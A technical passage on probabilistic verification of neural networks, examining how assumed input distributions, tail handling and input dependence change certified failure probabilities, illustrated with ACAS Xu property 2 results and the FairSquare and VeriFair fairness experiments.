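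Raising the limit on y₂ makes the condition rarer and the gap larger. For any limit t of 2 or more, y₂ ≥ t means x₁ ≥ t/2. The table uses a Gaussian truncated at −2 and 2 and rescaled so that the total probability is 1.

| Condition | Equivalent to | Uniform | Rescaled Gaussian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₂ ≥ 2 | x₁ ≥ 1 | 0.25 | 0.0656 | 3.8 |
| y₂ ≥ 3 | x₁ ≥ 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.0109 | 11 |
| y₂ ≥ 3.8 | x₁ ≥ 1.9 | 0.025 | 0.00084 | 30 |

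As the limit approaches 4, the ratio approaches 37.5, which is the ratio of the two densities at x₁ = 2. Assuming uniform inputs is the cautious choice here because this network exceeds its limit near the edge of the range. It would be the less cautious choice for a network that failed in the middle, because the probability that x₁ is within 0.2 of zero is 0.1 if x₁ is uniform and about 0.24 if it is Gaussian.

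More of the change comes from the Gaussian's smaller spread than from its bell shape. The uniform input has a standard deviation of about 1.15, against 0.67 for the Gaussian. Suppose x₁ follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.15 and no cut-off, while x₂ stays within its range. The probability that y₂ ≥ 2 is then 0.19, fairly close to the uniform value of 0.25. The probability that y₂ ≥ 3.8 is 0.05, twice the uniform value. Replacing a uniform distribution with a Gaussian can therefore raise or lower the probability of a rare event, depending on the chosen standard deviation.

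### What to do with the tails

A Gaussian variable has no upper or lower limit, but a network's inputs usually do. One way to handle the probability outside the input range is to discard it and rescale the rest, which gives what statisticians normally call a truncated distribution. Another is to move that probability onto the edge of the range. A sensor with a maximum reading does this, because it gives the maximum for every larger value.

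The choice of distribution hardly matters for y₂ ≥ 2, but it determines whether y₁ ≤ −2 can happen at all. If both neurons are positive, y₁ = −2x₂, so y₁ ≤ −2 requires x₂ ≥ 1, which within the allowed range means x₂ = 1. If only h₂ is positive, then x₁ is at most x₂ and y₁ = −(x₁ + x₂), which reaches −2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1. So y₁ ≤ −2 holds only on the line segment where x₂ = 1 and x₁ is between 1 and 2. Since y₂ is at least 2 on that segment, it is also the network's entire failure set.

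A line segment has no area, so its probability is zero under any distribution with a density, including the uniform distribution and the rescaled Gaussian. But in their corrected results for the Gaussian case, Goubault and Putot report a lower limit of 0.00006 and an upper limit of 0.00011. The lower limit is above zero, so their Gaussian cannot be the rescaled one.

Moving the tails' probability to the edge of the allowed range explains the numbers. The edge x₂ = 1 is three standard deviations above the mean, so x₂ would equal 1 with probability 0.00135. Multiplying this by 0.0668, the probability that x₁ ≥ 1, gives 0.00009, which is inside the reported limits. The procedure described for the aircraft benchmark would have this effect, because it divides the full Gaussian into intervals of equal probability and then trims each one to the allowed range. An interval entirely beyond the edge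 shrinks to a single point but keeps its probability.

The limits on y₂ support the same reading. They come in steps of 0.001 because there are 1,000 intervals of equal probability, and the reported limits are 0.066 and 0.067. Moving the tails to the edge gives 0.0668, which lies between them, while rescaling gives 0.0656, which lies below both.

The table compares these two treatments with a third, in which both inputs follow the full Gaussian and may leave their ranges.

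| Treatment of the tails | y₂ ≥ 2 | Failure (y₁ ≤ −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard and rescale | 0.0656 | 0 |
| Move to the edge | 0.0668 | 0.00009 |
| Keep, with unbounded inputs | 0.0669 | 0.00012 |

An analyst could reasonably describe all three as "Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of one third of the half-range". Across them, the probability of the common event varies by 2%, while the failure probability ranges from zero to about one in 8,000.

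### ACAS Xu under uniform and Gaussian inputs

Several groups have verified the same ACAS Xu specification under different input distributions, which provides something close to a natural experiment. Property 2, from Katz and colleagues, concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. In the version that Boetius and colleagues use, the distance is at least about 55,948, the aircraft's speed is at least 1,145, the intruder's speed is at most 60 and the two angles are unrestricted. The networks score five possible advisories and recommend the one with the lowest score. The property is violated when "clear of conflict" gets the highest score, meaning it is ranked as the worst advisory.

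Boetius and colleagues confirm that their inputs are uniform on this region. The Gaussian results come from ProbStar and from Goubault and Putot, who use independent Gaussians cut off at three standard deviations. They define the violation the same way, as the first output being larger than the other four. Both groups take the property from Katz and colleagues, so the input region should also be the same. Goubault and Putot divide the two angles much more finely than the other inputs, which is consistent with a region where the angles vary most.

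The table shows results for uniform and Gaussian inputs. For the uniform inputs, the estimates are exact rates from ProVe_SLR, and the certified limits are the ones Boetius and colleagues reached after an hour. For the Gaussian inputs, the estimates come from ProbStar's exact set propagation, and the certified limits come from Goubault and Putot.

| Network | Inputs | Failure probability | Certified limits |
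|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | Uniform | 0.0143 | 0.0112 to 0.0175 |
| 4-9 | Uniform | 0.0015 | 0.0008 to 0.0029 |
| 5-8 | Uniform | 0.0220 | 0.0197 to 0.0257 |
| 1-6 | Gaussian | 0.000019 | 0 to 0.0200 |
| 2-2 | Gaussian | 0.0354 | 0.0042 to 0.0809 |
| 2-9 | Gaussian | 0.0010 | 0 to 0.0775 |
| 3-1 | Gaussian | 0.0445 | 0.0165 to 0.0879 |
| 3-6 | Gaussian | 0.0336 | 0.0167 to 0.1111 |
| 3-7 | Gaussian | 0.0040 | 0.00006 to 0.1361 |
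| 4-1 | Gaussian | 0.0023 | 0.00001 to 0.0535 |
| 4-7 | Gaussian | 0.0410 | 0.0129 to 0.1056 |
| 5-3 | Gaussian | 0.0000000018 | 0 to 0.0394 |

No network appears in both groups, so these figures do not give a ratio for any one network. Comparing the groups' averages, or network 4-3 with network 4-1, would show almost nothing about the effect of the distribution because the networks differ far too much. Under the same Gaussian inputs, the failure probability of network 3-1 is about 25 million times that of network 5-3.

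Some of these numbers would be too imprecise to compare even if they came from a matching pair. ProbStar's probabilities are numerical estimates, and when Goubault and Putot repeated the calculation for network 1-6, they got values between 0.000007 and 0.000016, depending on how many processor cores they used. Their upper limit for that network is about a thousand times higher than ProbStar's estimate. More computation should narrow this gap, since they ran their analysis for less than a minute on each network, compared with an hour for the uniform limits.

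ε-ProVe is also much looser than the exact rates. Boetius and colleagues report its upper limits as 0.0361 for network 4-3, 0.0073 for 4-9 and 0.0452 for 5-8, between two and five times the true values. That margin comes from the tool's estimation procedure, so it gives no reliable protection against a wrong input distribution.

For any network, the two distributions limit the ratio between the Gaussian and uniform failure probabilities. A rescaled Gaussian cut off at three standard deviations has 2.4 times the uniform density at the centre of its range and about 1/37.5 of it at the edge. With five independent inputs these factors multiply, so the failure probability under Gaussian inputs can be at most about 80 times the uniform one (2.4⁵) and at least about 1/74,000,000 of it. For network 4-9, which has a uniform failure probability of 0.0015, the Gaussian value could be anywhere from almost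 zero to 0.12, a range too wide to be of much practical use.

A uniform distribution may well be more realistic than a Gaussian for the angle to the intruder, which covers a full circle centred on straight ahead. With the Gaussian cut off at three standard deviations, the density is about 90 times as high for an intruder directly ahead as for one directly behind. That ratio comes from the rule for choosing standard deviations, not from air traffic data.

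### The tails of the ACAS Xu inputs

The treatment of the tails has a visible effect on ACAS Xu too. Li and colleagues also report ProbStar results for property 2 on the same nine networks. They describe the violation as the first output being the *lowest*, which reverses the usual wording. But their lower limits on the failure probability match those in Goubault and Putot's table for eight of the nine networks, so both papers are almost certainly describing the same event.

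The ninth is network 1-6, where the lower limits are 0.0028 and 0.0000028. The difference looks like a misprint. Li and colleagues give the upper limit on the probability of safety as 0.997192, and inserting three nines gives 0.999997192, which agrees with the other table.

The upper limits on failure, however, are higher in Li and colleagues' table for all nine networks, each time by about 0.0134. For network 3-1 the limit is 0.0861 instead of 0.0726. The difference is the probability that at least one of five independent Gaussian inputs falls more than three standard deviations from its mean:

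1 − 0.9973⁵ ≈ 0.0134

One table leaves out the probability that an input falls outside the box, and the other counts it as undecided. For network 5-3, this undecided probability is about seven million times larger than ProbStar's estimate of the failure probability inside the box. Splitting the box more finely cannot remove the undecided probability, because it comes from inputs outside the box.

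The same floor seems to affect the hulls. For the tanh versions of networks 3-1 and 4-1, Li and colleagues report final intervals 0.0135 and 0.0136 wide. These widths suggest that the algorithm had settled nearly everything inside the box and that almost all the remaining uncertainty was in the tails.

Counting the tails as undecided is valid for the full Gaussian, but it does not fit this specification well. Property 2 applies only to inputs inside the box, so the network cannot violate it when, for example, an intruder is closer than the minimum distance. Conditioning on the box, which means discarding the tails and rescaling, matches the property's wording better and removes the extra 0.0134.

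The effect of the marginals could be measured directly with an existing verifier. As with the one-neuron network, someone could run Boetius and colleagues' algorithm under the uniform distribution, keep the boxes it decided, and recompute their probabilities under the rescaled Gaussian. The new limits might be wide at first, because the algorithm chose which boxes to split according to their uniform probability, but further splitting would tighten them and give a ratio for each network.

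## Why can dependence between inputs change a small failure probability so much?

A failure is often rare because several inputs have to take unusual values at once. If the inputs are independent, the failure probability is roughly a product of small numbers, one for each input. If the inputs share a cause, one unusual event can push them all to extremes together, which can make the failure hundreds or thousands of times more likely even though each input's own distribution is unchanged. For other failure sets, the same dependence makes failure less likely.

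### Several inputs that must all be high

The two-input example extends to d uniform inputs on [0, 1]. Suppose the network fails when their sum is at least d − δ, where δ is at most 1. The shortfalls vᵢ = 1 − xᵢ are also uniform on [0, 1], and the network fails when they add up to δ or less.

**Independent inputs.** The failure probability is the volume of the corner of the cube where v₁ + … + v_d ≤ δ. For one input this is δ. Each further input turns the volume into an integral over the previous one, so δ becomes δ²/2, then δ³/6, and in general

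δᵈ / d!

**Equal inputs.** If all the shortfalls equal v, failure means dv ≤ δ, which has probability δ/d.

**Worst possible dependence.** Let p be the failure probability. On the failing draws the shortfalls total at most δ. A single uniform shortfall averages at least p/2 over any fraction p of the draws, and it gets that low only if those draws contain its smallest values. The average total over the failing draws is therefore at least dp/2, so dp/2 ≤ δ and

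p ≤ 2δ/d.

Some joint distribution reaches this limit. It puts the smallest values of every shortfall, those from 0 to p, on the same draws and arranges them to total exactly δ. Two shortfalls can do this as v and p − v. Three can do it as p times the following numbers, where u is uniform on [0, 1]:

- u, u + ½ and 1 − 2u when u is below ½
- u, u − ½ and 2 − 2u otherwise

Each of the three variables is uniform, and their sum is always 3/2. Any larger number of inputs d can be split into pairs, with one triple if d is odd. On all other draws, every input's shortfall is above p, so the total shortfall is above 2δ and the network is safe.

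The table uses δ = 0.5.

| Inputs | Independent | All equal | Worst dependence | Equal ÷ independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.00026 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 384 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05 | 0.1 | about 186 million |

The last column is (d − 1)!/δᵈ⁻¹, so it grows as the failure set shrinks. With five inputs and δ = 0.1, the failure probability is 0.000000083 when the inputs are independent and 0.02 when they are all equal, a ratio of 240,000.

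Few real inputs are always equal, but they don't have to be. Suppose a common cause makes all five inputs equal on one draw in a hundred and they are independent the rest of the time. The correlation between any two inputs is then exactly 0.01. With δ = 0.5 the failure probability is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00026 ≈ 0.00126,

nearly five times the independent value. With δ = 0.1 it is about 2,400 times the independent value, because almost every failure now comes from the one draw in a hundred.

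### Many inputs with a weak correlation

Dependence can also be spread thinly over many inputs. Take a score that adds d standard Gaussian inputs with equal weights, and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of the score is the sum of d variances and d(d − 1) covariances:

d + d(d − 1)r = d × [1 + (d − 1)r]

The factor in brackets is 1 for independent inputs. With 100 inputs and r = 0.1, it is 10.9, so the standard deviation of the score is about 3.3 times as large as it would be with independent inputs.

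Such a small correlation has a large effect because the inputs share a component. Each input can be written as √r·c + √(1 − r)·eᵢ, where r is the correlation, c is a standard Gaussian shared by all inputs, and eᵢ is specific to input i. When the score adds 100 inputs, the individual parts largely cancel and contribute a standard deviation of 9.5, while the shared parts contribute 31.6 because they are identical and cannot cancel.

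Suppose the network fails when the score exceeds a threshold. The table gives this threshold as a multiple of the score's standard deviation when the inputs are independent, which is 10 for 100 inputs.

| Threshold | Independent | r = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.381 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.272 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.182 | 135 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.113 | about 3,600 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 0.065 | about 227,000 |

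The correlation is the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. The Gaussian tail falls faster and faster with distance, and at r = 0.1 a threshold of 4 is only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean of the wider score distribution. An analyst who checked the independence assumption on common failures could find a tolerable error and still be wrong by a factor of thousands on rare ones.

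Even r = 0.01 raises the probability at a threshold of 4 to 0.0023, about 70 times the value for independent inputs. A correlation that small is hard to detect in any one pair of inputs, because an estimate from 1,000 observations has a standard error of about 0.03. Its effect on the score is much easier to detect, because the score's variance nearly doubles. The effect also grows with the number of inputs. With the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image, r = 0.01 gives a probability of about 0.09.

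Negative correlation lowers the failure probability. The variance cannot be negative, so 100 inputs cannot all have pairwise correlations below −1/99. At r = −0.01 the variance factor is 0.01 and the threshold of 4 becomes 40 standard deviations, so in practice the failure never happens.

### Weights of opposite sign

If half of the 100 weights are +1 and half are −1, the common component cancels and the variance factor becomes 1 − r, which is 0.9 for r = 0.1. The failure probability at a threshold of 4 falls from 0.000032 under independence to about 0.000012, so assuming independence is slightly conservative for this network.

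For general weights w₁, …, w_d the factor is

1 − r + r × (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

A positive correlation therefore raises the probability of a high score if the square of the summed weights exceeds the sum of the squared weights, and lowers it if the square is smaller. With 55 weights of +1 and 45 of −1, both quantities are 100, so the correlation has no effect. Verification methods that replace the network with a linear function can run this check on the linear function, because they already have its weights.

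### When dependence lowers the probability

The sum of the inputs is high only if many inputs are high together. Some networks fail as soon as any single input is extreme. A network with output ReLU(x₁ − t) + … + ReLU(x_d − t), for example, gives a positive output whenever at least one input exceeds t. If a positive output is unsafe and each of 100 inputs exceeds t with probability 0.001, the failure probability is

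- 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095 if the inputs are independent
- 0.001 if they are all equal, since they then exceed t on the same draws
- 0.1 at most, since the probability of at least one event cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities

Independence is close to the worst case here. Dependence can add about 5% to the failure probability or divide it by 95.

The next table shows how five failure sets respond to dependence between two uniform inputs. "Opposed" means x₂ = 1 − x₁.

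| Network fails when | Independent | Equal | Opposed | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both inputs are at least 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| either input is at least 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.8 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fourth row matters for networks that compare two readings, such as the positions of two vehicles. When the readings are positively dependent, the difference between them tends to be small, so assuming independence overstates the risk of a large difference.

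### Moving probability between corners

One operation explains all five rows. A low and a high value for each of two inputs give four corners, two matched (both low or both high) and two mixed (one low, one high). The operation takes the same small amount of probability from each mixed corner and adds that amount to each matched corner. Each value of each input is still as likely as before, so the marginals don't change, but the inputs become more positively dependent. On a finite grid of input values, every change of dependence between two inputs is a combination of such moves and their reverses.

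The move's effect on the failure probability depends only on how many matched and how many mixed corners lie in the failure set. Suppose the low value is 0.5 and the high value is 0.95. If failure requires both inputs to be at least 0.9, only the matched corner with both inputs high fails, so the move raises the failure probability. If one input at or above 0.9 is enough for failure, both mixed corners fail but only one matched corner does, so the move lowers it.

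For the sum, moving probability from the mixed corners to the both-high and both-low corners can raise or lower the failure probability. With input values of 0.5 and 0.95, only the both-high corner reaches 1.8, so the move raises it. With 0.86 and 0.96, the mixed corners also reach 1.8 (0.86 + 0.96 = 1.82) but the both-low corner does not, so the move lowers it. The worst dependence from the two-input example therefore matches the top fifths of the two inputs but reverses the order inside them. Equal inputs also match the top fifths, but they pair the highest values with each other, which puts some sums further above 1.8 than necessary and leaves others below it.

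### When dependence makes no difference

If the failure set constrains only x₁, the matched and mixed corners always contain equally many failures, so no move changes the failure probability. Apart from differences of probability zero, only failure sets that constrain a single input keep the same probability under every change in dependence. Suppose raising x₁ from a to b causes a failure at one value of x₂. For the corners to balance, the same step must cause a failure at every other value of x₂. The same reasoning then shows that x₂ never affects whether a failure occurs.

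Only the dependence among the inputs that the failure set restricts affects the failure probability. If the set restricts three inputs out of a hundred, the other 97 can depend on each other and on those three in any way without changing that probability.

A verifier's bounds may change with the assumed dependence even when the true probability does not. In the small two-layer network from the previous section, the second output is at least 2 exactly when x₁ ≥ 1, so the probability depends only on the marginal of x₁. *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, bounds it between 0 and 0.2 for independent inputs and between 0 and 0.59 for inputs with unknown dependence. The inputs appear to be Gaussian, since uniform inputs would give 0.25, which is outside the first interval. If so, the true probability is about 0.067 in both cases. The second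 interval is wider only because the method combines intervals neuron by neuron and does not detect that x₂ has no effect on this event.

### Two joint distributions with the same correlation

Analysts who model dependence often estimate only a correlation. That does not determine the probability of a rare failure, because distributions with the same correlation can differ greatly in how often inputs take extreme values together.

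A Gaussian copula is the dependence between the entries of a correlated Gaussian vector. A t copula is the dependence between the entries of a multivariate Student t vector, which can be made by dividing every entry of a correlated Gaussian vector by the same random number. When that number is close to zero, all the entries become large in magnitude at once. The spread of the number depends on a parameter ν, called the degrees of freedom. As ν grows, the number varies less and the t copula approaches the Gaussian one.

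The upper tail dependence coefficient measures how often extremely high values of two inputs coincide. It is the limit, as u approaches 1, of the probability that one input exceeds its u-quantile given that the other exceeds its own. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* notes that this coefficient depends only on the copula, so changing the marginals does not change it.

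For a Gaussian copula the coefficient is 0 at every correlation below 1. For a t copula with correlation parameter ρ, *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives

2 T_{ν+1}( −√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)] ),

where T_{ν+1} is the cumulative distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the square root is √(5 × 0.5/1.5) ≈ 1.29, T₅(−1.29) is about 0.127, and the coefficient is about 0.25.

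The limit alone doesn't show what happens at the probabilities a verifier deals with. Suppose a network fails when both inputs exceed their thresholds. The table gives the probability that the second input exceeds its threshold given that the first does. Both copulas have a correlation parameter of 0.5.

| Chance that each input exceeds its limit | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 4 |
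|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.26 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0044 | 0.25 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying a row's first entry by any other entry in that row gives the corresponding failure probability. At the 5% level, this is 0.012 for the Gaussian copula and 0.017 for the t copula. These probabilities are hard to tell apart by counting, since 1,000 observations would contain about 12 joint exceedances under the Gaussian copula and 17 under the t copula. At the one-in-a-million level, however, failure is nearly 60 times as likely under the t copula as under the Gaussian.

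Both copulas come from elliptical distributions, the class for which Embrechts and colleagues call correlation a natural measure of dependence. Even in this class, correlation does not determine how often extreme values occur together. A t copula with correlation ρ = 0 and ν = 4 degrees of freedom has a tail dependence coefficient of about 0.076. Under this copula, if each of two inputs exceeds its limit with probability 0.001, both exceed their limits about 80 times as often as they would if they were independent.

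### Reading a tail coefficient of zero

A coefficient of 0 does not imply independence. In the Gaussian column, a joint exceedance at the one-in-a-million level is about 4,400 times as likely as it would be under independence. For such cases, *Investigating Extreme Dependences* describes a second coefficient, which ranges from −1 up to 1 and measures the dependence that remains in the tail. For a Gaussian copula it equals the correlation ρ. If each input exceeds its limit with a small probability p, the probability that both do shrinks roughly like p^(2/(1+ρ)). For ρ = 0.5 the exponent is 4/3, compared with 2 for independent inputs and 1 for the t copula.

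These coefficients also measure dependence only where both inputs are equally extreme, while a failure set may need one input beyond its 99.9th percentile and the other only beyond its 90th. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, argue that such measures can understate how strongly extremes cluster. They prove that this does not happen for the Gaussian copula, where the measures are largest when both inputs are equally extreme. For other copulas, a low coefficient is weaker evidence that a failure is rare.

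The t copula is not always the better model either. It uses one ν for all inputs, so the extremes of all inputs depend on the same random divisor. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil (2005) construct skewed and grouped versions that let the dependence vary more between inputs. Choosing among them requires data on joint extremes, which are rare by definition.

### Checking every pair is not enough

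With three or more inputs, knowing the joint distribution of every pair may not be enough to determine the failure probability. Let v₁ and v₂ be independent uniform shortfalls, and let v₃ be v₁ + v₂, minus 1 if the sum is 1 or more. Then v₃ is uniform and independent of v₁ and v₂ individually, so tests on two inputs at a time would not detect that v₁ and v₂ together determine v₃.

Suppose the network fails when the three shortfalls total at most δ = 0.1. This now happens when v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0.05, which has probability 0.00125. If all three inputs were fully independent, the probability would be 0.1³/6, or about 0.00017, so failure is 7.5 times as likely as under full independence. If v₃ is instead whatever brings the total up to the next whole number, the pairs are still independent, but the total is always 1 or 2, so the network never fails.

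Gaussian copulas cannot produce this example, because their pairwise correlations determine the whole copula, but looking only at the tail coefficients of pairs can still be misleading. *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management* (2024) shows that a Gaussian copula can have pairwise asymptotic independence (a tail coefficient of 0 for every pair) without having mutual asymptotic independence. One extreme input is then weak evidence that any other is extreme, but two extreme inputs together can make a third almost certain to be extreme. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5 and each has a correlation of 0.8 with x₃. If x₁ and x₂ both equal a high value q, then x₃ has a mean of 1.07q and a standard deviation of 0.38. It is therefore more likely than not to exceed q too, and the probability approaches 1 as q grows. A failure set that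 requires all three inputs to be extreme is then hardly less probable than one that requires only the first two.

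## What happened when the same models were verified with independent and with dependent inputs?

The most direct comparison comes from fairness verification, where researchers verified 13 small decision programs under one population model with independent inputs and two with dependent inputs. All 13 met the fairness requirement when the inputs were independent, but 7 failed it when the inputs were dependent.

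The requirement is unusual because it concerns dependence, limiting how much decisions may vary with sex. If sex is independent of the other inputs, a program that never uses sex cannot violate the requirement.

### The FairSquare experiment

Albarghouthi, D’Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, trained 11 programs on a widely used income dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Four are decision trees, four are support vector machines (here, linear classifiers that compare a weighted sum with a threshold), and three are ReLU networks with one or two hidden neurons. Two further programs are copies of a tree and a linear classifier, adjusted in women's favour. The scenario is an employer who sets salaries by these predictions, and the requirement is

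P(high salary | woman) / P(high salary | man) > 0.85.

This is demographic parity with a threshold of 0.85 instead of the usual 0.8. It sets only a lower bound on the ratio, so a program that favours women passes.

All three population models come from the same income data. The independent model draws every feature separately, including sex. The first Bayesian network draws sex, then capital gain from a distribution that depends on sex, then age, education and capital loss from distributions that depend on sex and capital gain. The second network adds one rule, which raises a person's age to their years of education if the age would otherwise be lower.

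FairSquare requires every random draw to be independent, so the population model has to create dependence through ordinary program steps, such as an if-statement that picks the capital gain distribution by sex. The tool then verifies the population model and the decision program as one program. Boetius and colleagues similarly put a linear map in front of a network to handle correlated Gaussian inputs.

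The table gives FairSquare's verdicts. The model names include the number of conditions in each decision tree (DT), variables in each SVM, and inputs and hidden neurons in each neural network (NN).

| Program | Training accuracy | Independent | First Bayesian network | Second Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT4 | 0.79 | fair | unfair | unfair |
| DT14 | 0.71 | fair | fair | fair |
| DT16 | 0.79 | fair | unfair | unfair |
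| DT16, adjusted | 0.76 | fair | fair | fair |
| DT44 | 0.82 | fair | unfair | unfair |
| SVM3 | 0.79 | fair | unfair | unfair |
| SVM4 | 0.79 | fair | unfair | unfair |
| SVM4, adjusted | 0.78 | fair | fair | fair |
| SVM5 | 0.79 | fair | unfair | undecided |
| SVM6 | 0.79 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| NN2,1 | 0.65 | fair | fair | fair |
| NN2,2 | 0.67 | fair | fair | fair |
| NN3,2 | 0.74 | undecided | undecided | undecided |

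FairSquare decided 32 of the 39 problems, 21 as fair and 11 as unfair. All 11 programs it decided under independence were fair, but 6 of them were unfair under the first Bayesian network. Both neural networks it could decide stayed fair under all the input distributions. The results were similar when the requirement covered only people aged 18 or over.

The paper's table marks the tree DT44 as unfair under the first Bayesian network, but according to its text, the tool ran out of time with the ratio between 0.70 and 0.88. The preprint, *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), contains the same contradiction. The totals of 32, 21 and 11 add up only if the table is right, and in a later rerun, another group also found DT44 unfair.

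Dependence made the verification slower as well. The main computation for DT44 took 64 seconds with independent inputs, 179 with the first Bayesian network and 484 with the second.

### Why a program that ignores sex can still fail

None of the decision trees uses sex as an input. If sex is also independent of the other features, those features have the same distribution for women as for men. Whatever a tree does with those features, it then gives the high salary to both groups equally often, so the ratio is exactly 1.

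The preprint concludes that every program will be fair under the independent model. The published version limits this conclusion to programs that do not use sex. The correction is needed because SVM4 uses it, though with a tiny weight.

Once the inputs are dependent, other features carry information about sex or ethnicity. Albarghouthi and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring program. College rank (lower is better) averages 25 for the majority group and 30 for a protected minority, with a standard deviation of 10. Work experience averages 10 years in both groups, with a standard deviation of 5. The program does not take ethnicity as an input. It hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5.

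These figures give hiring rates of about 19% for the majority and 9% for the minority, a ratio of 0.48. If the program multiplies experience by five before subtracting the college rank, the rates become about 87% and 82%, and the ratio rises to 0.95. The ratio rises because the program now relies much less on college rank, although ethnicity and college rank are as dependent as before. Dependence makes a program unfair only if the program relies on the features that differ between the groups.

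### One classifier worked through

The preprint includes the code for the adjusted SVM4 and the population models, so anyone can repeat that comparison by hand. The classifier's weight on capital gain is thousands of times larger than its other weights. In effect, SVM4 predicts the high salary for anyone with a capital gain above about $3,840. The adjusted version lowers that threshold to about $1,920 for women.

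In the Bayesian networks, women's capital gains have a mean of $568 and a standard deviation of $4,924, and men's have a mean of $1,329 and a standard deviation of $8,326. The independent model uses one distribution for everyone, with a mean of $1,078 and a standard deviation of $7,385. All of these distributions are Gaussian, and they give the following rates.

| Program and population model | Women with high salary | Men with high salary | Ratio |
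|---|---|---|---|
| SVM4, independent | 0.354 | 0.354 | 1.00 |
| SVM4, Bayesian network | 0.253 | 0.381 | 0.66 |
| Adjusted SVM4, independent | 0.454 | 0.354 | 1.28 |
| Adjusted SVM4, Bayesian network | 0.392 | 0.381 | 1.03 |

All four ratios agree with FairSquare's verdicts. They also show that the adjustment brings women almost exactly level with men under the Bayesian network but favours women by 28% under the independent model, a difference that is not visible in the verdicts.

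The correlation between sex and capital gain in the Bayesian network is only about 0.05, so an analyst might reasonably dismiss it. Correlation reflects the difference between the two means but little of the difference in spread. If women's capital gains kept their lower mean but had the same spread as men's, the ratio would be 0.91 and SVM4 would pass.

The comparison isolates the effect of dependence well, but not perfectly. The marginal distribution of capital gain is a single Gaussian in the independent model and a mixture of two Gaussians in the Bayesian network, though its mean and standard deviation are nearly the same in both. The share of all people who receive the high salary barely changes, from 35.4% to 33.9%, so a specification about that share would have given almost the same result under both models.

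However, the value of 0.66 is not an estimate for real employees. In both models, about 44% of people have a negative capital gain, even though capital losses are a separate variable.

### VeriFair and the undecided cases

In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) reran all 39 problems with a sampling tool called VeriFair. It draws people from the population model, runs the program on them and counts the favourable decisions in each group. It stops once it has enough draws to tell which side of 0.85 the ratio lies on, with at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. As with ε-ProVe, that probability accounts only for sampling error, so the results are estimates rather than certified bounds.

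VeriFair found all 13 programs fair under independent inputs. It found the same 7 unfair under both Bayesian networks: DT4, DT16, DT44 and the four unadjusted linear classifiers. All three neural networks stayed fair. VeriFair decided every problem in less than 200 seconds.

Every program gets the same result under both Bayesian networks, but the two are hardly separate tests because they differ only in a rule that changes the age of about 2% of the people sampled.

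The programs that turned unfair have training accuracies of 79% to 82%, compared with 65% to 78% for those that stayed fair. A likely reason is that the more accurate programs rely more on capital gain, which differs far more between women and men in these population models than age or education does. Thirteen programs trained on one dataset are too few to say whether more accurate programs are generally more sensitive to dependence.

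The ratio can also change a lot while the verdict stays fair. For NN3,2, VeriFair used about 21,000 accepted draws under independence but 308,000 under the first Bayesian network. The tool generally needs more draws when the ratio is close to the threshold, so NN3,2 probably passed by a much smaller margin with dependent inputs. For NN2,1, the number of draws hardly changed.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a much larger network that recognizes sketches of dogs, using learned models to generate sketches from the United States and from other countries. The network recognized dogs drawn outside the United States only about 59% as often as those drawn in the United States. They did not run a version with independent inputs, so this test does not show the effect of dependence.

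### Dependence among the other features

A population model can correctly represent the link between sex and each feature but still treat the features as independent within each group. *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) addresses this with a verifier called FVGM, which represents the correlations among features with a Bayesian network. FVGM handles linear classifiers by determining which combinations of features have weights that add up to the threshold, and how probable those combinations are.

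A made-up example shows why this can matter. Suppose a program adds two features and makes a favourable decision if the sum is at least 1. Each feature is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for men and −0.1 for women. For each sex, each feature's distribution is the same in both of the last two rows.

| Dependence between the two features within each sex | Women | Men | Ratio |
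|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.198 | 0.240 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 0.264 | 0.299 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the program fails if the features are independent within each group and passes if they are correlated. Here the independence assumption makes a fair program look unfair, the opposite of its effect in the FairSquare experiment.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that earlier verifiers for linear classifiers lose accuracy because they model correlations imprecisely, and report more accurate results with FVGM. However, they compare different tools, so the algorithm changes along with the treatment of dependence. The FairSquare experiment isolates the effect of the population model better because it runs one tool under several population models.

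### Can the result carry over to safety?

Seven of the 13 programs changed verdict, but this share is a poor basis for predicting how often verdicts would change under other specifications. Demographic parity compares two groups, and the independent model removes every difference between them except the group label. A safety specification usually has no such label, so assuming independence does not determine the verdict in advance.

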